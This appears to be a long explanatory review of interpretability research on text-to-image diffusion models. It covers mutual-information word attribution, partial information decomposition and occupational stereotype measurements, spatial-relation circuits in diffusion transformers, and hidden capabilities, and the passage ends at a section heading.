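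These formulas need the probability of an image, which a diffusion model never outputs. Kong and colleagues recovered it from the denoiser's errors. The method comes from Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*, who extended a theorem about noisy communication channels that Guo, Shamai and Verdú published in 2005. Take an image x, mix it with random noise at every possible noise level, let the best possible denoiser estimate the noise each time, and add up the squared errors:

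−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² dα + constant

Here α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, x_α is the noisy image, ε is the true noise, ε̂ is the estimate and E is the average over random draws of noise. The logarithm is natural, so dividing the result by 0.693 converts it to bits.

The formula works because an improbable image is hard to denoise, since the best estimate leans towards more common images. If a collection has only one image, the denoiser always recovers it, so the total error is zero and the probability is 1. (The constant drops out for a finite collection like this.) With two equally common images, the total is exactly 1 bit, however much they differ. The denoiser confuses nearly identical images unless the noise is very faint, but each confusion adds only a small squared error, whereas very different images produce large errors but only under heavy noise.

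The same identity holds when the denoiser also receives a prompt y. Subtracting one version from the other removes the constant:

log p(x | y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α | y)‖²] dα

The left side is the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the prompt makes the image more probable. The right side is how much the prompt reduces the denoising error, summed over all noise levels. The average of either side over many images and prompts is the mutual information.

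For a single image, this estimate varies a lot from one draw of noise to the next. Kong and colleagues found a steadier version by expanding the squares:

‖ε − ε̂(x_α)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² = ‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² + a cross term

The cross term multiplies the error that remains with the prompt by the difference between the two estimates. For the best possible denoiser, it averages to zero. If the remaining error were correlated with anything the denoiser could compute, the denoiser could use that correlation to improve its estimate, so it would not have been the best possible one. Dropping the cross term gives

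i(x; y) = ½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α | y)‖² dα

Only the squared distance between two estimates remains, without the true noise. Guidance multiplies the difference between these estimates, so the measure adds up how much the prompt changes the denoiser's estimate at each noise level.

This version can't be negative, which suits a heat map, but it records only how far the prompt moves the estimate, not whether the move helps. Suppose that at one point the true noise is 1.0 and the estimate without the prompt is 0.6. If the prompt moves the estimate to 0.8, the point contributes 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 under the original formula. If the prompt moves it to 0.4, which is worse, the point contributes 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. Under the new formula, it contributes 0.04 in both cases. The two versions agree only on average, not for each image.

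To measure one word's contribution, Kong and colleagues gave the denoiser the full prompt and then the prompt without that word, and took the squared distance between the two estimates. This distance is a sum over the positions of the image grid, so each position's share can be shown on a map of the image. A position's share is not quite the information that the word carries about that position alone, because the denoiser estimates each position from the whole noisy image.

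The calculation requires an existing image and two passes through the denoiser at each noise level. With 100 noise levels, that makes 200 passes, as many as a guided run of 100 steps. Deleting the word and generating a new picture takes a similar amount of computation, so the measure saves little as a forecast. However, it might explain why some deletions have no effect.

### Words that add nothing in context

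Kong and colleagues show a photograph whose caption includes the words "turboprop airplane". The map of mutual information for "airplane" alone covers the aeroplane. The conditional map hardly shows it, because "turboprop" already implies an aeroplane. Together, the maps suggest that the model had linked "airplane" to the object, and that the word is redundant in this caption. Someone who saw only the conditional map might think the model had never made that link.

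The hospital photograph fits the same pattern. The attention map for "bed" covered the bed, but the conditional information was low.

In 100 captioned photographs, the correlation between the two measures was 0.89 for nouns. For 70 examples of other words, such as verbs, adjectives and prepositions, it was only 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero. Kong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that much of the information in abstract words is also in the rest of the caption. However, a word would also have a conditional value near zero if the model had never learned to use it in combination with others. For example, "left" in "a dog to the left of a cat" might add nothing because the model doesn't use it, even though no other word in the caption gives the same information.

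### Matching captions and finding objects

A test of word order makes that explanation plausible for some words. The researchers used the ARO benchmark, in which a model must choose between a photograph's true caption and one with parts swapped, such as "a boy sitting on a chair" and "a chair sitting on a boy". They chose the caption with the higher mutual information. On the benchmark's relations, this method was right 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 51.4 per cent for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1. An earlier method that compared raw denoising errors scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

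The 69.1 per cent figure weights every type of relation equally, although some types have 10 test pairs and others thousands. Of the 23,937 pairs, 15,482 involve "to the left of" or "to the right of", and on these the measure scored 51.2 and 49.3 per cent. Weighting the published results by number of pairs gives about 56 per cent, compared with just over 50 for OpenCLIP.

The measure did best on relations such as "wearing" (84.1 per cent) and "sitting on" (78.9), where the swapped caption is usually absurd whatever is in the photograph. With left and right, both captions are sensible, and only the photograph shows which is correct. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may come mainly from "low-hanging fruits". The test suggests that Stable Diffusion has learned more about who does what to whom than OpenCLIP's scores imply, but it provides no evidence that the model can distinguish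 left from right.

The conditional information map located objects slightly less accurately than attention did. On 6,927 pairs of images and captions from COCO, it overlapped with the object's true outline by 33.6 per cent on average, compared with 35.4 per cent for DAAM, the summed attention map, and 14.9 per cent for a mask over the whole image. DAAM's overlap rose to 42.8 per cent when the researchers collected its maps under the noising procedure they had used for the information estimate.

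An object's outline is an awkward standard for judging the conditional maps, which measure information. The maps concentrate on the most distinctive details, such as an elephant's ears and tusks, and leave much of the body blank. They can also include things outside the object, such as a vapour trail that helps to identify an aeroplane. A map can therefore have a low overlap score and still be right about what the word contributes. Overlap was also an unreliable test of the attention maps, since a high score did not show that a map was right.

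### Deleting words from captions

Kong and colleagues tested the measure more directly by deleting words from captions and seeing how the picture changed. They took a real photograph and its caption and ran a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noise that would produce the photograph. Running the sampler forwards again with the same caption almost always recovered the photograph. They then ran it forwards with one word missing and measured how much the pixels changed. They did this for 100 photographs, ten from each of ten object categories.

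The published version of the paper gives Kong and colleagues' correlations between each measure and the change in the picture. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for:

| | Conditional mutual information | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, whole images | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Share of variation explained | 12% | 6% |
| Correlation, individual pixels | 0.27 | 0.21 |
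| Share of variation explained | 7% | 4% |

Information was the better predictor on both counts, but it left 88 per cent of the variation between images unexplained. The pixel figures are averages over images, so squaring them gives only a rough guide to the variation explained. The researchers call information "a much better predictor" at image level, which is generous because the sample was only 100 images. At that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.34 runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.50, so an advantage of 0.10 could easily be due to the choice of photographs. The published errors of about 0.01 are far too small to include that uncertainty.

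Measuring change by pixel distance may also have lowered the correlations, because a slight shift of a patterned background can count for more than the disappearance of a small object.

### Does little information mean little effect?

Kong and colleagues argue that a small value implies a small effect, but that a large value does not determine what the effect will be. A correlation cannot express this difference. Even if the correlation were low, someone editing a picture could use small values to identify words that are safe to delete.

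The argument is sound when the value is exactly zero along the whole path from noise to picture. Removing the word then never changes the denoiser's estimate, so a deterministic sampler takes the same steps and produces the same picture. If the value is small but not zero, the picture can still change, because a small early difference can grow over the later steps. The researchers use this mechanism to explain why words with high values sometimes change the entire image, but it can also apply to words with small values.

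Guidance also amplifies the difference. At a guidance strength of w = 4, the sampler applies five times the difference measured in an unguided information estimate, even before that difference starts to grow.

The researchers report that they "generally observe" small effects from deleting words with low values, and they show examples. A more convincing test would count how many deletions changed the picture substantially among all the words below some threshold. The correlation of 0.34 can't replace that count. A modest correlation would result if low values always meant small effects and high values could mean anything, but it would also result from many other patterns. It's plausible that low values mean small effects in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but this evidence can't guarantee that a particular deletion will have little effect.

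The claim about large values has better support. In one photograph, the pixel-level correlation with the actual change was 0.73 for information and 0.77 for attention. In another, where a single word changed the whole picture, the correlations were 0.25 and −0.21. Both measures highlighted the object, but neither showed that the change would spread to the rest of the picture.

### Separating overlap from interaction

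A high conditional value can arise for two reasons. A word may carry information that no other word has, or it may matter only in combination with another word, like the raised hand and the direction the person faces. Conditional mutual information adds these two together. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, tried to separate them with partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two words carry about an image into four parts:

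i(A, B; x) = r + u_A + u_B + s

Redundancy, r, is the information that either word provides alone. Unique information, u_A or u_B, comes from only one of the words. Synergy, s, is the information that only the two words together provide. Word A therefore carries r + u_A, word B carries r + u_B, and the two together carry r + u_A + u_B + s. These are three equations with four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts before they can calculate the others.

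Zawar and colleagues define redundancy through the surprise of a word, h(A) = −log p(A), which is large for rare words. Seeing the image lowers the surprise by the information the word carries, so h(A | x) = h(A) − i(A; x). Their formulas are

r = min[h(A), h(B)] − min[h(A | x), h(B | x)]

u_A = i(A; x) − r

s = i(A, B; x) − i(A; x) − i(B; x) + r

In the sky example, each word has a surprise of 1 bit before the image is seen and 0 after, so redundancy is 1 and synergy is 0, as expected. In the raised-hand example, seeing which side the hand is on doesn't change the surprise of either word, so redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1. The researchers also use a conditional version, which treats the rest of the prompt as known throughout.

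The leading example is the prompt "he swung a baseball bat". The word "baseball" may look redundant to a person but matter a great deal to the model, because "bat" could also mean the animal. For the resulting picture, "bat" had high synergy with "baseball" and lower synergy with "He" and "swung". Another prompt used "mole" to mean a spy among coworkers, but the model drew the animal, and the synergy between "mole" and "coworker" was low.

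The examples make sense, but low synergy describes the second failure more than it explains it, because Zawar and colleagues calculate the maps on the finished picture. If that picture shows an animal, it will hardly reflect a joint meaning of "mole" and "coworker". They collected 242 prompts with ambiguous words but support their argument with selected pictures, so it is unclear how often low synergy accompanies a wrong meaning.

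The researchers also deleted words that their maps marked as redundant. When a prompt included a laptop and a mouse, removing "mouse" barely changed the image, whereas removing "laptop" changed it drastically. In another image, the model had drawn a giraffe with a face like a cow's, and removing "cow" made little difference. Attention and conditional mutual information had both been high for "mouse" and "cow", so a high conditional value doesn't guarantee a noticeable effect. These examples don't establish that redundancy is a better predictor, because the researchers report no correlation over all their deletions.

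### Occupations, gender and ethnicity

Zawar and colleagues then used redundancy to look for stereotypes. If the model already associates "doctor" with men, they reasoned, "male" and "doctor" should overlap more than "female" and "doctor". They combined 188 occupations with each gender, generated a picture for each of the 376 prompts from the same seed, and rescaled the redundancy values to run from 0 to 1:

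| Occupation | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.871 | 0.090 |
| Plumber | 0.605 | 0.038 |
| Judge | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Babysitter | 0.240 | 0.531 |
| Teacher | 0.098 | 0.419 |
| Average of all 188 | 0.286 | 0.194 |

The same procedure with four ethnic labels used 752 prompts. The average redundancy was 0.133 for "Black", 0.233 for "Asian", 0.236 for "Hispanic" and 0.255 for "Caucasian". For individual jobs, "athlete" overlapped most with "Black" (0.321) and "butcher" with "Caucasian" (0.474). For "engineer", the gap between "Asian" (0.156) and "Black" (0.126) was small.

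Many of these patterns match familiar stereotypes, but the researchers also conclude that, on average, the model is less likely to generate women, or Black people, for any occupation. Redundancy can't establish that, because every prompt in the study specified the gender or ethnicity. A direct test would be to generate many images from the prompt "a doctor" with different seeds and count how many show women or Black people. The study also used only one picture per prompt, so the value for any single job could depend on the seed.

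### Problems with the redundancy formula

The formula can give a positive overlap where there is none. Suppose captions specify a colour, red or blue, and a shape, cube or ball, and all four combinations are equally common. "Red" supplies 1 bit about the colour and "cube" supplies 1 bit about the shape, so they share no information. Each word has a surprise of 1 bit before we see the image and 0 after, as in the example with the sky. The formula therefore gives 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information.

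Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, describe the same fault in an earlier measure that took the smaller of two amounts of information. Such a measure compares how much information two sources carry but not its content. Zawar and colleagues separated positive from negative contributions to avoid this fault, but the separation does not help with the red cube.

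How common each word is creates another difficulty. Suppose A has a surprise of 4 bits and carries 0.10 bits about a pixel, while B has a surprise of 6 bits and carries 0.05. The formula gives

r = min[4, 6] − min[3.90, 5.95] = 4 − 3.90 = 0.10

This is the information in A, the more common word. B's unique share is then 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The same thing happens whenever the difference in surprise is larger than the amounts of information involved. This should usually be the case, because a word twice as common as another has 1 bit less surprise, and the scale on Kong and colleagues' maps ends at 0.15 bits per pixel. For most pairs of words, the published formula would therefore return the information in the more common word, whether or not the other word overlaps with it. If "male" is more common than a job title, its high "redundancy" with that job may only mean that "male" had a strong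 effect on that picture.

Zawar and colleagues take the word probabilities from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, rather than from the image model. They use the probability BERT assigns to a word with no surrounding text. The two models learned from different data, so their probabilities may be inconsistent when combined. If a word has a probability of 1/16 under BERT and carries 5 bits of information about an image under the diffusion model, the implied probability of the word given the image is 32/16, or 2, which is impossible.

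They also treat the non-negative estimate of information as if it were the log-likelihood ratio for each image. The example with the noise estimates showed that the two can have different signs on a single image. The decomposition depends on distinguishing informative from misleading words, and this substitution removes part of that distinction.

Replacing the formula would not settle the matter, because information theorists do not agree on a definition of redundancy. If a feature appears only when two independent words both call for it, each word alone carries 0.311 bits about it. Griffith and Ho report that researchers agree only that the redundancy in this case is between 0 and 0.311 bits. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, still find that some of the properties researchers want in a definition are incompatible, so no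 definition is best for every purpose. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that read images, uses a definition under which all four parts are non-negative, so its redundancy values mean something different from those in DiffusionPID.

Synergy inherits this disagreement, but conditional mutual information does not. Its definition is standard, and the difficulty lies in estimating it.

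### How good are the estimates?

All of these measures assume that the network is the best possible denoiser, but *Information-Theoretic Diffusion* gives evidence that real networks are not. The paper further trained two published diffusion models for small photographs to reduce denoising error, which noticeably improved the estimated probabilities of test images. At some noise levels, the original networks did worse than a simple formula that treats the images as Gaussian noise with the right variance. An information estimate is the difference between two errors measured with an imperfect network, so it can be too high or too low.

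Finding the true statistical relationship between words and images requires a nearly perfect denoiser. But the non-negative version also measures how far a word moves this network's estimate, even if the network is poor. That is closer to what someone needs to predict the network's response.

Deleting a word also differs from not knowing it. The comparison should average over all the words that could fill the gap, but the denoiser receives a shorter caption and treats it as complete. People may leave "bed" out of a caption because the image has no bed, so the word's absence can itself be informative. The shorter caption may also be ungrammatical. When Zawar and colleagues removed "desk" from one prompt, it became "The was a sturdy table perfect for working". Part of any change in the estimate may be a response to the odd sentence.

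### Information measures on newer models

These measures have one advantage over attention maps for joint-attention models. Li and colleagues found that in Qwen-Image, the meaning of a prompt does not stay with the tokens that first encode it, so a map for one token can miss much of a word's effect. An information estimate compares the denoiser's output with and without the word, so it doesn't depend on how the word's effect reaches the output. Deleting the word before the text encoder runs also removes any trace it would have left in other tokens. Kaplan and colleagues blanked tokens after encoding, which leaves those traces in place.

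Kong and colleagues suggest that their approach could help with models available only through an interface. However, the calculation needs the denoiser's output at chosen noise levels, not just a finished picture. Zawar and colleagues list closed models as a limitation for this reason.

Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *RFMI*, adapted the estimate to models that predict a velocity instead of noise, and applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, and u is the velocity, the information between an image and its prompt is

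i(x; y) = ∫ E[ t/(1 − t) · u(x_t | y) · (u(x_t | y) − u(x_t)) ] dt

The last factor, in brackets, is again the difference that the prompt makes. The researchers first trained small models on 40 artificial problems with known answers, where the estimate matched or beat four alternatives. For pictures, they found that the formula worked better with the guided velocity than with the ordinary prompted velocity, although the derivation covers only the ordinary one.

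Wang and colleagues then generated several pictures per prompt, kept those with the highest information and fine-tuned the model on them. Scores on four difficult parts of a benchmark rose by 2.6 to 3.8 points, for example from 58.0 to 61.8 for shapes and from 61.2 to 64.0 for numbers of objects. This suggests that the estimate can be used to pick out pictures that fit their prompts. But they compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, not with one fine-tuned on randomly chosen pictures, so some of the gain may come from the extra training itself.

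*Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025) also uses the link between denoising error and information for training. It relates the same log-likelihood ratio to a loss that contrasts matching and mismatched captions, again assuming an optimal denoiser.

RFMI measures whole prompts and does not test the effect of removing a word. The correlations of 0.34 and 0.27 therefore apply to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net with cross-attention. DiffusionPID also used mainly Stable Diffusion 2.1, although Riedl and Rosas cite it as a study of diffusion transformers. Repeating the deletion experiment on a joint-attention model would require only the model's weights and a larger set of captioned images, with no new theory.

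## Can models that draw equally well work differently inside?

Two models can get similar scores on a task while processing the prompt in different ways, and so can respond differently when someone rewords it. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw two shapes in a given arrangement. Some models received the prompt through a pretrained language model, and others received a random vector for each token. Both groups learned the task, but adding the word "the" to the prompt made the models that used the language model misplace the shapes, while it hardly affected those that used random vectors.

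### One task, two text encoders

The training set had 10,000 small images, each showing two different shapes on a grey background, one red and one blue. Each shape was a circle, a triangle or a square. Unless the shapes overlapped, the caption gave one of eight relations: left, right, above, below or one of the four diagonals. A typical caption was "red triangle is above blue circle". The researchers varied the wording of the relation and left out each colour word half the time.

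The image model was a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, based on an open model called PixArt. The two main versions differed only in their text encoder. One used T5, a large language model that mixes information from the whole caption into each token's vector. The other gave each token a fixed random vector and added a second vector to mark its place in the sentence. In this version, "circle" in fifth place always has the same vector, whatever the other words are.

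Another version had random vectors without the place markers, so it could not distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". It drew the right shapes in 86 per cent of pictures but matched colours to shapes in only 42 per cent. About half of the pictures with correctly matched colours also had the right relation, as expected for a model that can tell "above" from "left" but not which shape comes first.

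With place markers, the random-vector model drew the whole arrangement correctly in 84.3 per cent of pictures, compared with 80.8 per cent for the T5 model. These figures use a lenient standard, which counts the first shape as "above" the second if it is more than eight pixels higher. Under a stricter standard, the scores were 75.8 and 74.9 per cent.

### Two heads in sequence

Wang and colleagues then looked for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. In the random-vector model, they found two cross-attention heads that work one after the other.

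The first is head 8 in layer 2, which processes the relation. From the first denoising step, when the image is pure noise, its attention to the word "above" is strongest at the top of the canvas and fades towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head can produce such patterns without a picture because its query at each position depends on the position's grid location, and the key for "above" matches queries from near the top. The head's output then marks those positions as the place for the first shape.

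In head 3 of layer 4, marked positions attend to the matching shape word, such as "square", and receive the information needed to draw that shape. This head is most active from step 4 to step 8 of 14, after the relation head has marked the canvas.

To test whether the model depends on these heads, the researchers switched off parts of their attention. Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words reduced accuracy on relations from 67 to 33 per cent. (The intact model scored lower here than in the larger evaluation.) Random placement would pass the lenient standard at most about 30 per cent of the time, so the model retained little control over position. Removing the other head's attention to the shape words reduced accuracy on shapes only from 90 to 76 per cent, which suggests that other components also carry information about shape. Doing the same to any other head had little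 effect in either test.

They also checked that the second head uses the first one's output. The second head showed no clear pattern of attention when they gave it only the vectors that mark grid positions, but it attended to "square" from the marked positions when they added the relation head's output. Similar relation heads appeared in three of the four model sizes. The smallest model had none and rarely drew the right relation.

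### A relation inside a shape word

The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model, so the researchers masked one token at a time after T5 had encoded the caption. Masking the relation words, the colour words or filler words made little difference. Masking the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, colour matching and relations by 50 per cent, and masking the first lowered accuracy on relations by 15 per cent. Masking the end-of-sentence token made the model fail on every measure.

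By that stage the image model hardly needs the word "above", because T5 has already encoded the relation in the vector for the second shape.

To find the relation inside the vector, Wang and colleagues split it into a sum:

V(second shape word) ≈ V_shape2 + V_colour2 + V_shape1 + V_relation

Each part is an average effect. For example, the relation part for "upper left" is the average shift in the vector across captions with that relation. In T5's output, only the second shape's identity could explain 37.5 per cent of the variation between vectors, and only the relation could explain 12.1 per cent. After a small trained network adapted these vectors for the image model, the figures were 14.9 and 21.3 per cent, so training had made the relation more prominent.

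Once they knew what to look for, the researchers found a head in layer 3 that turns the relation part into a gradient across the canvas, much as the relation head does in the random-vector model. Both models use gradients to position shapes, but they get the relation from different tokens.

The researchers then changed the relation without changing any words. For the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they took the vector for "square", subtracted the "lower left" part and added three times the "lower right" part. The shapes moved to the new arrangement and kept their colours. The evidence is sample pictures with no success rate, and the new relation was three times its normal strength. The edit alone shows that the model can take a relation from this vector, and the masking test shows that it normally does, although an attention map for "square" would not show this.

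### What one extra word does

The training captions never had "the" directly before the name of a shape. The researchers tested each model with several small changes of wording. The scores are the proportion of pictures with the right shapes, colours and relation, by the lenient standard, and the table includes a third model that used CLIP's text encoder:

| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
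|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle (as in training) | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.759 |
| square is above the circle | 0.862 | 0.498 | 0.782 |
| square above circle | 0.823 | 0.608 | 0.762 |
| square above the circle | 0.842 | 0.400 | 0.768 |
| the square is above the circle | 0.833 | 0.529 | 0.794 |

Adding "the" before the second shape in the prompt lowered the T5 model's score from 0.808 to 0.498. The model drew the right shapes in the right colours more often (0.894, up from 0.820), so a test that checked only the objects would have shown an improvement. But the share of those pictures with the right relation fell from 98.5 to 56 per cent.

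The circuits explain the contrast. The extra word, "the", comes after the relation words, so in the random-vector model their vectors stay the same and the relation head can match them as before. The second shape word moves one place along, but this model doesn't get the relation from it. In the T5 model, "the" changes the vector for the second shape word, and the image model uses part of that vector to position the shapes, so they move if the change resembles a relation.

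Wang and colleagues measured the alteration and found that it did resemble some relations, particularly those that put the first shape on the left. In the resulting pictures, the first shape was on average 34 pixels to the left of the second and 25 pixels above it, on a canvas 128 pixels wide. The average should have been close to zero because the prompts covered all eight directions. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the bias is towards the upper or lower left, but its coordinates indicate upper left.)

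We could not have inferred any of this from the original scores of 0.843 and 0.808, which cover only sentences in the training form. Knowing the circuit is not quite enough either, because the CLIP model also depends mainly on the second shape word and hardly on the relation words, yet its score rose from 0.759 to 0.782. The circuit shows which vector to check, and the text encoder determines whether "the" pushes that vector in a harmful direction. That push can be calculated without drawing any pictures, but Wang and colleagues calculated it only after seeing the model fail, so they explained the failure but did not predict it.

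By the strict standard, the random-vector model's score fell from 0.758 to 0.717 with one "the" and to 0.614 with two. The T5 model's score fell much further, from 0.749 to 0.306 with one "the".

### Different mechanisms or different descriptions?

Researchers have found the same thing in simpler networks. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2 (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). Small changes in the settings or the starting weights led networks to learn different algorithms from the same training data, and some networks ran several in parallel. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes two ways of sorting a list, only one of which still works on longer lists. Longer lists therefore reveal the difference, as the word "the" does in the drawing models.

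Some of these mechanisms may be the same one described in two ways. The sorting paper cites later work arguing that some apparently different solutions are versions of one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of a single small network, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in language models that differ in structure but compute the same function. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it examined were not interchangeable.

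This objection is weaker against the comparison of the T5 and random-vector models. Masking the relation words harms only one of the two models, and adding "the" also harms only one, so the difference between them isn't just in how we describe them. The objection does apply to any claim that the two named heads fully explain the random-vector model or are the only correct explanation of it.

Even if two models produced identical pictures for every prompt and seed, they could respond differently when someone changes their activations or weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that each draw the same symmetrical skull. One of them doesn't represent the two sides as symmetrical until its final layer. An internal change could therefore widen only one eye socket in that network but both in the other.

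### Abilities that prompts do not bring out

A model can also have an ability that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. They made the request with a list of numbers for colour and size instead of a sentence.

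At regular points in training, the researchers tried three ways of getting a small blue circle. The ordinary request worked almost every time after about 8,000 steps in some of the five training runs, but never became reliable in the others. The other two methods were strengthening the "blue" component inside the network and asking for a more intense blue than usual. Each worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

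Neither method worked before that point, so the interventions were not making the circle blue by themselves. In another test, the researchers put the part of the fully trained network that processes the request into earlier versions of the same network. The ordinary request then worked from about the same point in training as the interventions. This suggests that the model learned to combine "small" and "blue" before it learned to connect the request with that ability.

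A model trained on photographs of faces that included no women in hats still failed to produce them on request after 2 million steps, but it could produce them when the researchers changed its internal activations.

Incomplete captions can add to the problem. People rarely write "red strawberry", so a model may learn red as part of what "strawberry" means. Park and colleagues reproduced this by hiding the word "red" in captions for red triangles. As they hid it more often, asking for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and eventually red ones. When they hid it half the time, the ordinary request for a blue triangle still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, but asking for an exaggerated blue worked in every run after about 1,000 steps.

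*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) extended this work to models that read captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". The researchers froze the trained model and searched for a vector that would produce the picture they wanted when added to the encoded prompt. With balanced training data, both the prompt and the added vector worked more than 90 per cent of the time. As the researchers made one feature rarer, accuracy declined slowly until the feature appeared in about 1 per cent of the training images, then dropped sharply. When no training image had a square in front, the prompt failed completely, but the added vector still worked more than half the time.

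The researchers had to find each vector using pictures of the target, so the vector may supply information the model lacks. But the frozen weights must still turn that information into a picture, and they could not always do so. When the training captions named fewer than two of the four features (the colour and shape of each object), average accuracy fell below 30 per cent even with the added vector.

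*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found a similar gap between what a model draws when asked and what it can draw in FLUX.1, a much larger model. When the researchers asked for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, 36 per cent of the pictures had the requested colour. They traced the problem to internal features, which are patterns of activity that they could measure and adjust. The words "stop sign" activated features for red, which often outweighed the effect of "white". Suppressing a red feature in the image and three related features in the text raised the share of pictures with the right colour to 82 per cent, but 14 per cent of the pictures no longer showed a recognisable object. This happened with all 30 seeds for a blue strawberry, perhaps because redness is part of how the model draws a strawberry.

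### Do large models read relations this way?

Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model similar in design to their small ones. It was poor at the task, and only 8 of 30 pairs of objects gave results good enough to study, because some objects tended to appear on one side whatever the prompt said. The researchers masked each token in the prompt that worked best, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that the information about position was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns.

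They consider this consistent with the small models, but it only partly matches the T5 model, which hardly depended on the relation words. They also identified three heads whose weights would let them turn a relation into a gradient. It is encouraging that the same method finds candidate heads in a larger model, but one prompt is too little evidence to establish how PixArt-Sigma places objects.

*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that many large models don't need T5 to do the mixing. The researchers replaced each token's vector with an average taken from unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same place. The averaged vectors kept the word's meaning and position but lost all information about the rest of the prompt, much like the random vectors with place markers. On the GenEval benchmark,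 Stable Diffusion 3 scored 63.9 with the averaged vectors and 66.0 with the normal ones, while FLUX.1 scored 70.7 and 70.4 respectively.

FLUX.2's score fell more, from 82.3 to 71.3. Its score for prompts with two objects fell from 92.7 to 58.9, and for matching colours to objects from 66.8 to 49.5. The older U-Net models failed almost completely. A vision-language model compared pictures made with the two sets of vectors and rated the stripped version at least as good in only 4 per cent of cases for Stable Diffusion XL and 0.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

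Spingarn and colleagues then trained a small transformer and a small U-Net on coloured shapes, following the approach of Wang and colleagues. Both used T5 as the text encoder. With stripped vectors, the transformer's pictures were at least as good as those it made with normal vectors in 67.6 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26.3 per cent for the U-Net. The image model's design therefore matters as well as the text encoder. The judge's instructions counted two equally poor pictures as a tie, so these percentages overstate how often the stripped version produced a correct picture.

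These results show that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 can often work out a prompt from separate words in order. The models may still use the mixed information when it is there, and experiments with misleading prompts suggest that FLUX.1 does. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts containing an ambiguous word that people can understand from context but models tend to get wrong. For "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", for example, the model drew a zebra crossing. In 93 per cent of the cases, the wrong meaning was already in the text encoder's output.

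The researchers then encoded the misread phrase alone ("standing zebra") and put the result back into the full prompt. The share of wrong readings fell from 94 to 14 per cent in FLUX-schnell, the version of FLUX.1 that Spingarn and colleagues tested, and from 79 to 20 per cent in FLUX-dev. The starting rates are high because the researchers chose prompts that tend to be misread. But the drop shows that FLUX.1 follows information from the surrounding words, even though it can often do without it.

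This mixing can also change the meaning of a word that is not obviously ambiguous. In "a businesswoman on a runway", the vector for "runway" produced a fashion runway, but with "businessman" it produced an airport runway. Encoding "runway" separately produced an airport runway for the businesswoman too.

Kaplan and colleagues found such transfers in 11 per cent of pairs, which seems low next to the heavy mixing in the small T5 model. Their test may miss relations, because it only checked whether a picture drawn from one item's vector contained another item. If the vector for "circle" carried the relation "above" but not the square, the picture would show only a circle, and the test would record no transfer.

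Colours can also end up on the wrong object, as when a prompt for a red apple and a blue cup gives a red cup. Fixing this problem, called attribute leakage, requires knowing where a colour word becomes attached to an object. *TIE* (2026) blocked attention to an attribute word in one layer of CLIP's text encoder at a time. Blocking it in the first layer often weakened or removed the attribute in the picture, while blocking it in later layers had much less effect. Some of the connection between words therefore forms in the encoder's first layer.

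In joint-attention models, text tokens also take in information after the text encoder has finished, as Qwen-Image's template tokens do. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) studied how FLUX copies properties from a reference picture into a new one. Transferring the text tokens from one run to another usually carried over the reference picture's colour or style, and transferring only the blank padding tokens worked almost as well. Neither transfer affected a person's identity, so the model must copy identity some other way.

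## Why can a one-word change redraw the whole image?

A diffusion model draws a picture in many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In the early steps, the noisy image could still become many different pictures, and a small difference can change which one appears. Changing one word in the prompt can be enough to do this, even if the new word describes only one small object. For many seeds it isn't enough, so the same edit can redraw one picture and leave another almost unchanged.

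### How repeated steps amplify or absorb a change

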